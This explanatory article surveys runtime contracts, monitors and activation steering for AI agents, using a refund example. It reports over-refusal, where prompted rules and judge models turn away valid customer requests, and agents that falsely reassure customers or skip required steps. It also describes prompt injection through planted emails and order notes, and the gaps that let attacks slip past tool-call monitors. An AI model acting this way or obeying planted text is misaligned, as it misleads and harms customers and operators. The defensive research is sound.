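# Runtime Contracts and Internal Interventions for AI Safety

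## Three places to apply safety measures to an AI agent

Runtime contracts and internal interventions are two kinds of safety measure that act on an AI agent while it is running. An agent here is a language model that works in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a database or an email account. A runtime contract is a machine-checkable statement of what the agent must, may and must not do, enforced by the software around the model. An internal intervention changes the numbers the model computes as it produces the next word, without changing the model itself. In most safety work, developers instead train the model until it behaves well and then release it.

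A safety measure can act on a model's weights, its activations or the actions it proposes. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customer messages and adopts a policy described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), which requires an approval before any refund and limits each refund to $42. The agent can call one tool that looks up the shop's policy and obtains an approval, and another that pays refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $50 it cost. Training acts on the model's weights long before this message arrives. An internal intervention acts on its activations while it computes, and a contract acts on the action it proposes just before the refund is paid.

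### From the message to the payment

The message reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function with fixed numbers inside it, called weights. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Ordinary software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such passes. The weights are the same for every pass and every customer, and only the text differs.

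Within one pass, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe this as a stream in which each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The model then decodes the final vector into its prediction of the next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations. In GPT-2-XL, a tiny model by present standards, with 1.5 billion weights, each has 1,600 numbers. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text, so a complaint about a cracked kettle and a complaint about its colour produce different ones. Much research rests on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the size of a vector's component along that direction indicates how strongly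 the concept is present. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that this linear relationship only needs to be approximate, provided that pushing activations along the direction affects behaviour predictably. They do not claim that it holds for every concept, layer or model.

At some point the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments (here, a refund of $50). The request is just more tokens, and no money moves until the harness, the ordinary software around the model, recognises the format and runs the function. The harness then appends the result to the text for the model's next pass. It also keeps the trajectory, the ordered record of everything the agent did and received in one run. Because every call goes through the harness, the harness can refuse one. Under the policy above, it compares the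 proposed $50 with the limit before running the refund function, blocks the call, and sends the model a short explanation instead of a receipt. The agent can then propose a smaller refund or hand the customer over to a person. Xiao and colleagues put their check at this point because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls, and some of those effects cannot be reversed.

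### What training does to the weights

Training for safety comes in several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments, then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score highly. Some newer variants skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In constitutional AI, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) summarises it, the model criticises and revises its own output against written principles, and developers use this as training data. A later approach trains the model to reason about a written specification before it answers. In the refund case, the model might reason that the shop set the limit and the customer has no authority to lift it, so the agent should offer $42 or ask a colleague.

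A well-trained agent will usually respect a limit that the shop has written into its instructions. It will also often act sensibly in a situation that no rule foresaw, which is the main attraction of training. But the weights don't contain the $42 figure. Bhardwaj argues that training shapes general tendencies and cannot enforce the constraints of a particular deployment. Models do follow most instructions most of the time, but nothing compels them to. Bhardwaj also cites experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) in which safe behaviour in text did not carry over to tool calls, so an agent that declines a refund in text may still issue it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* adds that the human judgments behind the training vary and contain errors.

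### Attacks, and how to count them

Customers may be dishonest, and so may the people who write the documents an agent reads. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to bypass the restrictions on its output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies it as a kind of direct prompting attack because the attacker interacts with the model directly. A customer who words a complaint so that the agent drops the refund limit is attempting something similar.

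In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. For instance, someone other than the customer may plant a sentence in an order note or an email telling the agent to send the refund to a different account. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's request and the planted sentence as one run of tokens, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has patched. Through it, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. In a chatbot, the same kind of attack might only produce a misleading answer. The paper stresses that in an agent it can trigger actions, and that a small error early in a trajectory can grow into a large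 one by the end.

Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that success rates for prompt injection were falling as training methods improved, yet Help Net Security puts the rate at about 50% for an attacker who gets ten attempts. Both can be true, because a success rate of less than 7% per attempt would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that attempts are independent, while real attackers learn from their failures.

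An attack success rate should be read alongside the false-positive rate, the share of permitted actions or harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. A harness that refused every refund would have an attack success rate of zero, but the shop would soon switch it off. If a shop receives 10,000 legitimate refund requests a month, a false-positive rate of 1% means that it refuses 100 refunds it owes.

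### Two lines of descent

Runtime contracts are a much older approach than internal interventions. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might run a hostile program. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The panel set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these conditions. Much of GCOS III ran with the memory checks suspended, and the system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,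 far too many to verify.

A language model with billions of weights fails the size condition by a far greater margin, which is a good reason to place the check in the harness. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) draw on the same history in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* to argue that safety belongs there. Anderson's panel also acknowledged that a reference monitor presupposes that the system knows who each user is and that the hardware works. The refund check likewise presupposes that the approval in the record is real.

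The word "contract" comes from software engineering. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. Each side benefits from the other's duty, and the courier does not have to deliver a parcel that is too heavy. In a program, the code that calls a routine must meet a precondition, and the routine must then meet a postcondition. A broken precondition means the caller has a bug, and a broken postcondition means the routine has one.

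Meyer objected to programmers testing every input just in case, because he thought a precise contract would let each side rely on the other. He assumed that both parties were honest, whereas Anderson's panel assumed malice. Contracts for agents use Meyer's form to guard against a party that may be malicious. Bhardwaj keeps Meyer's preconditions and adds rules that must hold for a whole session, while Xiao and colleagues divide a contract into an assumption (the policy service supplies valid authorisations) and a guarantee (the agent then refunds only within the authorised limit). In both systems, software checks the agent's compliance at every step because the agent is not trusted to comply.

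In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that a monitor that watches a run step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce at most safety properties. These are rules whose violation occurs at a definite point in the run and cannot be repaired by any later event. "No refund before approval" is a safety property, but "a confirmation eventually follows every refund" is not, because the confirmation may still arrive later. Schneider also observed that a monitor for a stricter rule enforces the looser one as well. It is therefore easy to prevent every violation if false positives are acceptable, since in the extreme case the monitor can enforce a rule that permits nothing at all.

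Internal interventions come from a different research community, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Ostermann and colleagues trace them back to image generators, in which shifting an internal vector along one direction changed the expression on a face, and to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value made generated text cheerful or gloomy. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, a way to steer language models with two prompts and no training. They subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from its activations for "Love", then added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". The continuation was affectionate.

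A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name. It drew on a school of cognitive neuroscience that studies patterns across populations of neurons rather than the wiring between single cells. It also divided the work into reading, which means finding where a network represents something like honesty, and control, which means changing that representation. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still uses this division. Safety work uses probes for reading and activation steering for control. Probes are small classifiers that estimate from the activations whether a concept or a risk is present. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the activations or removes it.

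### What each place can guarantee, and what it cannot reach

Safety measures can apply to an agent's weights, activations or actions, and what they guarantee is clearest for actions. As long as every refund goes through the check, the check blocks the $50 payment every time, whatever the customer wrote and however the model arrived at the figure. It also still works if the shop switches to a different model. But it allows a $40 refund for an undamaged kettle if the refund has been approved. The contract also does little to prevent harm from what the agent says. If the harness blocks the payment, the agent can still tell the customer the money is on its way. A contract can search the agent's text for fixed patterns, but no list of patterns covers every way of saying something false. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection runs against their contracts, most of the attacks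 that got through involved no harmful tool call.

That false reassurance passes through the activations before it becomes text, so a probe for dishonesty might flag it there, and steering might make it less likely. How reliable these methods are depends on whether a direction that researchers found with one set of prompts still tracks honesty in a quarrel about a kettle, which has to be tested by experiment rather than proved. Ostermann and colleagues consider it an advantage of steering that an operator can switch it off and get the original model back, which is hard to do after retraining. However, a shop that rents its model over the internet normally has no access to the activations, so it must leave these measures to the company that runs the model.

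Training has the broadest effect of the three, because the weights contribute to every token the agent produces, but it gives the weakest assurance about any single token. The *International AI Safety Report* describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. This approach is called defence in depth. How much another layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the existing layers. For example, a refund limit adds a great deal if it still holds after a planted email has manipulated the model, but very little if it blocks only payments the trained model would have declined anyway.

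## Writing a contract and checking it before each action

The shop's refund policy requires approval before any refund and forbids refunds above $42. A program cannot check this policy until someone has decided exactly what counts as an approval and what should happen to a call that breaks the rule. ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, turns a policy like this into an enforceable contract in several steps.

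### From a sentence to a formula

The first step replaces the policy's words with predicates, which are tests that come out true or false for a given action of the agent. Some predicates concern what happened, such as whether the agent called the refund tool or whether a call's result contains a certain text. Others compare a quantity, such as the refund amount or the number of refunds so far, with a bound. ContrAgent offers about twenty predicates and evaluates them without a language model, so the same action with the same history always gives the same answer. The refund policy needs three: *refund* (the agent calls the refund tool), *approval* (the policy tool has returned an approval) and *amount ≤ 42*.

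A contract's definitions need care. One example rule from Xiao and colleagues permits a refund once the agent has called the policy tool, even if the lookup returned a refusal. Testing the result is safer, but the lookup might time out and leave no result to test. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes a method for writing contracts with the people who own a policy, and insists on distinguishing a lookup that found nothing from one that failed. If required evidence is missing or out of date, the agent may only decline to decide or pass the case to a person.

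A predicate can also miss events it should cover. Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the system can send one. If the shop's agent can also reach the payment service through a shell, a test for calls to the refund tool won't catch payments made that way.

Each predicate describes a single action, while the policy is partly about order. ContrAgent expresses order in linear temporal logic over finite traces, where a trace is the sequence of the agent's actions in one session. The logic adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

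- "always p" holds if p is true at this action and at every later one.
- "eventually p" holds if p is true at this action or at some later one.
- "next p" holds if there is a following action and p is true at it.
- "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later action, and p is true at every action before that.

Customer messages and tool results change what the predicates can read, but they don't count as steps. "Next" therefore refers to the agent's next action, and not to the answer it gets to the current call. With these operators the refund policy becomes:

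(not *refund* until *approval*) and always (if *refund*, then *amount ≤ 42*)

In the usual symbols this is (¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42). The "until" operator, U, requires the approval to happen at some point, so an agent breaks the contract if a customer only asks about opening hours and the session ends without an approval. The worked example from Xiao and colleagues has this requirement. Elsewhere they give a weaker version, which adds "or no refund ever occurs", and a shop would almost certainly want that one.

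Few shop managers would spot the difference in the symbols. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formula with placeholders, ordinary code fills in the predicates, and the system translates the result back into plain language for a person to review. The review matters because models make translation mistakes. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification that restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The model's translation dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged a harmless change to a single appointment.

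### Assumptions

A contract also has an assumption, which may refer only to things outside the agent's control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. In the worked refund example, the assumption is "true", so the guarantee always applies. A more realistic assumption would be that every approval from the policy service includes a valid order number.

ContrAgent gives each contract one of three values as the run proceeds. The value is FAIL if the agent has permanently broken the guarantee while the assumption could still hold. It is IDLE if the assumption has permanently failed, in which case the agent cannot be at fault. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, which covers both a contract the agent has kept so far and one under which it still has an obligation to meet. Whoever has to repair the system can use the value to decide whether to check the policy service (IDLE) or the agent (FAIL).

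But this alone would leave a loophole, because an attacker who slipped one malformed approval into the session would release the agent from its guarantee. ContrAgent's enforcement rule therefore also rejects events that permanently break an assumption. The harness can suppress the malformed approval before the agent receives it, but suppressing a result does not undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

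### The refund, event by event

ContrAgent treats each formula as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of true and false predicates. The refund guarantee needs three states. The automaton starts in Waiting and moves to Approved when an approval arrives. A refund in Waiting, or a refund above $42 in Approved, moves it to Broken, where it stays.

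Before the harness runs a call, the monitor tries it on the automaton. If the call leads to the Broken state, the harness refuses it and the monitor removes it from the trace, which restores the previous state. Xiao and colleagues work through only the $50 refund below, but the other rows follow from their definitions.

| Event | True predicates | Monitor's state | Harness's response |
|---|---|---|---|
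| The customer asks for $50 | None, since this is not an action | Waiting | Passes the message to the model |
| The agent proposes a $40 refund | *refund*, *amount ≤ 42* | Broken, then back to Waiting | Blocks the call and tells the agent to check the policy first |
| The agent calls the policy tool | None yet | Waiting | Runs the tool |
| The tool returns an approval | *approval* | Approved | Passes the approval to the model |
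| The agent proposes a $50 refund | *refund* | Broken, then back to Approved | Blocks the call and states the limit |
| The agent proposes a $42 refund | *refund*, *amount ≤ 42* | Approved | Pays the refund |
| The session ends | None | Approved | Records no violation |

The $40 refund is acceptable in itself, and the harness would have paid it three rows later. A filter that examines one call at a time cannot detect the problem, because only the order of the calls is wrong.

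By default, a contract blocks any call that violates it, but it can instead redirect the call to a safer alternative or escalate it to a person. The shop could, for example, send the $50 claim to a member of staff. In each case the model receives a structured message with the contract's identifier, a short explanation and any action it should take next.

In practice, ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that the run has yet to satisfy and simplifies it after each action, rather than building the whole table of states. Once the approval arrives, only "always (if *refund*, then *amount ≤ 42*)" remains. The work per action therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session, but the monitor may detect some violations late. Suppose a badly written contract requires a supervisor to sign eventually but forbids anyone from signing. No run can satisfy it, but the remaining formula looks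 the same after every action, so the monitor may detect the violation only when someone signs or the session ends.

### Rules that only the end of a run can settle

Suppose the shop adds the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund. This rule is not a safety property, because after the agent pays the $42 refund, no later event can put the monitor into Broken.

Schneider's result that a monitor of this kind can enforce at most safety properties holds because the monitor has only the steps so far, and the run could stop at any of them. It must therefore reject any beginning that would be unacceptable as a complete run, even if a later step would have corrected the problem. A monitor that enforced "a confirmation eventually follows" would have to reject the refund, because the confirmation has not happened yet. In Schneider's own example, a customer has already paid a seller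 for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. Schneider's monitors end the run at a violation, whereas ContrAgent lets the agent try again. Schneider also considered that variant and found that it does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

A requirement that something happen by a deadline is a safety property. The harness can enforce "a confirmation within three actions of the refund" by refusing any other third action if the confirmation hasn't happened yet. Schneider noted that a monitor cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. ContrAgent handles the strictest case, in which the confirmation must be the next action, by telling the agent which tool to call and rejecting every other call.

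Even then, the agent can finish without meeting its obligations. At the end of a session, ContrAgent lists every obligation still open and prompts the agent to meet it. If the agent doesn't, the contract's value becomes FAIL. By then the shop has paid the refund, so the operator only learns that something went wrong.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that only stop or refuse actions. A harness that can also act could send a missing confirmation itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language in which the end of the agent's task can trigger a preset action. This would work for a standard confirmation email, but not for a message that only the agent could write.

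Another remedy is to withhold something until the agent has finished. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The enforcing software holds €300 from the start. It pays the agency once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, and returns the money to the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. The software cannot make the agent finish the job, but it can make either payment itself.

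### What other designs can express

The refund contract also has gaps unrelated to the end of the run. It would allow five refunds of $42, though another predicate limiting the number of refunds would fix that. A more awkward gap is that a single approval satisfies the approval requirement for the rest of the session. If the customer has two orders, approval for the first also allows a refund on the second. The available systems differ in which of these gaps their rules can close.

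AgentSpec's rules have the simplest form. Each names a triggering event, some conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The event doesn't have to be an action of the agent, so a rule for a self-driving car can start when a pedestrian appears. The language has no operators for time, but its conditions are ordinary program functions that receive the trajectory, so a programmer could write one that searches the trajectory for an approval of the same order. But the requirement that approval come first would then be inside the function's code, where it is much harder for a tool to compare it with other rules. AgentSpec can also respond by asking a language model to re-examine the plan, and the outcome then depends on a model's judgment again.

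VIGIL's rule language can require two events to involve the same value. Li and colleagues developed it for rules such as "validate a file before using it", where the file differs from one run to the next. In their main example, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. It estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The agent validates the final output but not the estimate, and each call looks fine on its own. VIGIL's rule requires the agent to have validated the same estimate that it uses in the later step. A similar rule would require a refund to have an approval for the same order.

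VIGIL checks such a rule with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver receives the rule's requirement and the facts of the run so far, including the pending call. If the two contradict each other, the agent has broken the rule, and the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction, which identifies the call at fault. Because a missing validation counts as a violation, the record of the run must be complete. Li and colleagues assume that it is, but they describe a case where this fails. A script wrote an archive and deleted the original file within one call, so the monitor could not detect that no integrity check had happened between the two steps.

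Some rules depend on facts that appear nowhere in the run. For example, a shop might require that refunds go to the original payment method, which is recorded only in its database. One of Xiao and colleagues' contract libraries leaves out rules that need database facts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that lets a rule query the database directly. One of its rules allows the agent to open an order only if the agent has already identified the user and the database lists that user as the order's owner.

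Agent-C also intervenes earlier than the other systems, checking a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the partial call already breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice, until the call complies or it runs out of attempts. This requires token-level control of the model, which customers of commercial models don't have. Kamath and colleagues also provide a version for closed models that resamples the whole call, so Xiao and colleagues are only partly right to describe Agent-C as reliant on token-level control. Both versions enforce the rule, but resampling the whole call discards more of the model's output.

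None of these rules directly checks where a value came from. Suppose the agent sends an approved $42 refund to an account number it found in a planted email. The order of events and the amount are both correct. Xiao and colleagues group the 2025 systems CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as defences that track data and privileges through a run to stop this kind of attack. In a typical information-flow system, a value from an untrusted source carries a label, anything the agent derives from it gets the same label, and the harness blocks sensitive calls whose arguments carry that label. Li and colleagues instead describe Progent as a list of permissions for individual tool calls. They also note that information-flow systems limit what untrusted content can influence, but do not check duties such as validating a file first.

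ContrAgent can approximate this tracking by treating an account number as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output and not in the user's message. This catches a copied number but misses one that the model has rewritten. More fundamentally, Schneider's analysis implies that a monitor can't determine whether the email influenced the payment, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the email had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "never pay an account number that came from an email", but this would also block payments to a customer who emails a genuine change of account.

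Proof-Carrying Contracts allows the widest range of rules. The parties write down the conditions that must always hold, such as spending no more than €2,000 including fees, and describe what each tool can do. With every call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call keeps to the contract whatever the tool returns. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The agent can divide the budget in any way, and nobody has to work out in advance which payments are safe. In the travel example, an attacker plants a message asking the agent to send the family's passport to an unknown address. The checker can't detect the attack, but it blocks the call because the address is not on the contract's list, so no valid proof exists.

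But the agent must find the proofs, which can be much harder than checking them. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a booking service can charge a fee that its description omits, the agent can prove that it is within budget and still overspend. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract.

### Several contracts on one agent

A real shop would have many contracts, covering refunds, customer data, discounts and so on. Monitors that only block actions are easy to combine. Schneider showed that running several together enforces all of their rules at once. ContrAgent works this way. It checks each contract separately and allows a call only if no contract rejects it, so adding a contract can never let through a call that the others would have stopped.

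However, it can leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to do. Suppose one contract requires an approval in every session and another forbids any call to the policy tool. Each is reasonable alone, but no session can satisfy both. Before a run, ContrAgent tests whether all the assumptions and guarantees in its library can hold together. If they can't, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that conflict and checks whether the assumptions within each group are compatible. If the first contract applies only to staff who may issue refunds and the second only to staff who may not, the two never apply together, and ContrAgent reports no conflict.

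The test can miss conflicts that arise only in some runs. Suppose one contract requires the agent's next action after a refund to be an entry in the accounts, and another requires it to be a message to the customer. The agent cannot do both, so after any refund the harness will reject whatever it tries. But the test only checks whether some run satisfies both contracts, and a run with no refunds does, so the shop would not discover the conflict until its first refund.

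Ng and colleagues claim more generally that when no two monitors observe the same kind of event, the combined harness enforces every rule and the work of verifying it stays manageable. When monitors share events, that work can grow exponentially, although Ng and colleagues expect it to remain tractable for the small monitors in typical use. The condition is hard to meet. Even the shop's first two rules, on approvals and amounts, would fail it if the shop wrote them as separate contracts, because both concern refund calls. By Schneider's result, monitors that only block actions would still enforce both rules. Sharing events becomes dangerous when one control changes an action that another has already checked.

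Suppose the shop adds a control that corrects refunds against the current price list. The agent proposes $40, which passes the $42 limit, and the new control then raises the refund to $45. The shop pays more than its limit even though each control worked as intended. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated purchasing system with three controls, which cover the agent's authority, its budget and the quality of its data. In one case, the order was worth 29.07 at an out-of-date price, under an authority limit of 40.80. The data control substituted the correct price, which raised the order to 52.53. A system that ran each check once, on the original order, approved it.

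Besanson's remedy is to apply the corrections first and then run every check again on the action that will take place. The same precaution would apply to a contract that redirects a call, if the harness runs the replacement itself. The sequence of corrections can also change the result. Besanson's budget control could shrink an order to fit the remaining money, and running it before the price correction rather than after gave a different result for 86 of the 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets tested. If the budget control runs first, it shrinks the order based on a wrong price, and the order's size is not recalculated once the price changes.

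These figures don't indicate how often such failures occur in practice, because the simulation didn't use a language model and Besanson deliberately set the authority limit between the order's value before and after the correction. They show that the sequence of corrections should be written into the policy, where someone can review it. Besanson's proof that rechecking works covers corrections that settle after a single application. With three or more corrections, one may make an earlier one necessary again, and Besanson leaves open whether the process would always end.

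## How well contracts block forbidden actions

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but SOPBench was the only one where the contracts blocked a live agent that could react to a refusal. On the other three, the contracts checked recorded runs. SOPBench covers seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a university. In each task, a customer asks for something the organisation's written procedure either permits or forbids. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that do not go through. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with 40 tasks per setting and three trials.

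| Condition | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With no rules, the agent did almost everything customers asked, including about two-thirds of what it should have refused. Adding the procedure to the prompt stopped most of these violations, but the agent also turned away many customers with valid requests. The second model blocked so many calls that the agent completed only a quarter of its permitted tasks. Longer procedures widened these differences. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted requests when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent's success stayed at or above 77% and its safety at or above 92% at every length.

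Xiao and colleagues then replaced the model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and kept the same contracts. Safety with the rules in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%. Under ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98%, but task success fell from 90% to 68%. The monitor gives the same verdict on a call whichever model proposed it, but completing the task still depends on the model. Even with the stronger model, task success in the healthcare setting fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes didn't try again after a refusal, although it was allowed to.

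A shop's own contracts will probably not reach 98%. SOPBench's procedures are explicit trees of conditions, so Xiao and colleagues could compile them without interpreting ambiguous prose. When they replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the same contract library caught only about 75% of 5,435 violating runs, and 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. To check whether the monitor had misread events, they corrected its most influential predicate by hand, but this raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the missed violations broke rules that no contract covered, but they do not explain why so few of these violations occurred in the live test. The false positive rate in the replay was under 1% for 19 of the 23 models and at most 4.5%.

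Two of the three people behind ContrAgent work at Sponsio Labs, whose software it grew out of, so they have a commercial interest in these results. The models tested are also old, which matters little for the monitor's verdicts. But newer models could well follow a long procedure better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so the comparison with prompting may no longer hold.

### Planted instructions

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, hides an attacker's text in emails, calendar entries and search results, then records whether the agent does what the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues replayed published runs from 22 models against contracts they had written without looking at the attacks. The contracts block a call with outside effects, such as a payment, if its target appeared in a tool's output, was never mentioned by the user, and isn't among those the task legitimately needs. The attack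 success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

The 0.8% figure is probably optimistic because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A longer list would let more attacks through, and a shorter one would block more legitimate requests. A replay also stops at the first blocked call, so it cannot show whether the agent would have recovered and finished the user's task, or what an attacker would have tried next after learning how the contracts work.

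Xiao and colleagues also report a much lower attack success rate of 1.7% for "trace-learned" contracts, which they derived from recordings of the attacks, including the attackers' own addresses. They scored these contracts on the same recordings, so the figure is in-sample. They call it a diagnostic, and the 5.3% figure is the one to use when judging protection against new attacks.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with the defences that come with AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The contracts cut attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer ordinary task. A classifier that looks for injected text cut attack success to 7.95%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 72.6% to 41.9%. LlamaFirewall, a guardrail, had the lowest attack success rate of the other defences, at 1.75%, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tasks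 the agent completed under it. A filter in which a language model removes tools that the task doesn't need cut attack success to 6.84%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks with it as with ContrAgent. The filter adds about 500 milliseconds to each call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for the contracts, but a team concerned mainly with injection might reasonably prefer it.

Information-flow systems can reduce attack success further, but the agent may complete fewer tasks. *SPA* (2026) presents one in which the agent plans before it acts. On AgentDojo, planning without flow control held attack success to 0.4%. Adding flow control reduced it to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. A bank might accept that loss for a few dangerous tools, but probably not for everything its agent does.

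### Right results by the wrong procedure

Most benchmarks score an agent by its results, such as whether the database ends up correct. τ²-bench does this for customer-service agents in retail, airline and telecom settings. Xiao and colleagues turned 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents into contracts and checked 4,464 recorded runs by four models. Their strict score counts a task as passed only if the agent got the right result and broke no contract in each of its four attempts.

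Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, got the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the setting. Its strict score was 0% in all three settings, largely because of one rule. The policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did this in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, its strict scores rise to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% on results alone.

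Other violations were less trivial. In 46% of o4-mini's successful telecom runs, the agent broke a rule requiring it to look up the customer's data usage before taking certain actions. Skipping the lookup didn't change the result in these runs, but it might have with a different customer. A contract that blocked the premature action would have forced the lookup.

These numbers describe how the agents behaved and not how accurate the contracts are, because nobody labelled the runs independently.

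### Violations that span several steps

Li and colleagues compared their monitor, VIGIL, with human labels. They collected 152 runs in which agents used skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. People judged that 72 runs broke a rule in the skill's documentation and 80 did not. Each system tested received the same policies and recordings.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
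|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on how common violations are, and nearly half the runs in this test contained one. If only one run in a hundred did, the same error rates would produce about ten false alarms for every real violation, and staff might soon stop reading the alarms.

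The choice of cases also favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues dropped runs whose recordings lacked the evidence to judge them, and rules whose meaning was unclear. A deployed monitor can't drop either. They also gave AgentSpec rules that look only at the pending action, although its conditions can read the whole trajectory, so its 34 is probably too low. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL had almost no lead over the best rival. On AgentDojo, it caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, while the Claude judge caught 297 with 34. One member of the VIGIL team works at a company, Riema Labs.

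AgentSpec did better in its own developers' tests. Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on an agent that controls a robot arm in a home, using instructions such as pouring water over a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the result shows that the language can express those rules, but the agent could still carry out a dangerous instruction if nobody had described the hazard.

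Their test on a coding agent also suggests how often such rules interrupt people unnecessarily. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them for inspection. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of those, about one in six, harmless and let them run. In the category for unsafe handling of stored data objects, all 24 flagged programs were harmless.

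### What gets past the monitor

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to include the attacker's message in its reply. Better contracts on tool calls would not stop these attacks. Xiao and colleagues found the same limit on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded runs that people labeled safe or unsafe. Their contracts caught 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of their alarms were correct, which puts them slightly ahead of the benchmark's human baseline on a score combining the two measures. The runs they missed were unsafe because of what something meant in context, which tests on tool names and arguments can't capture.

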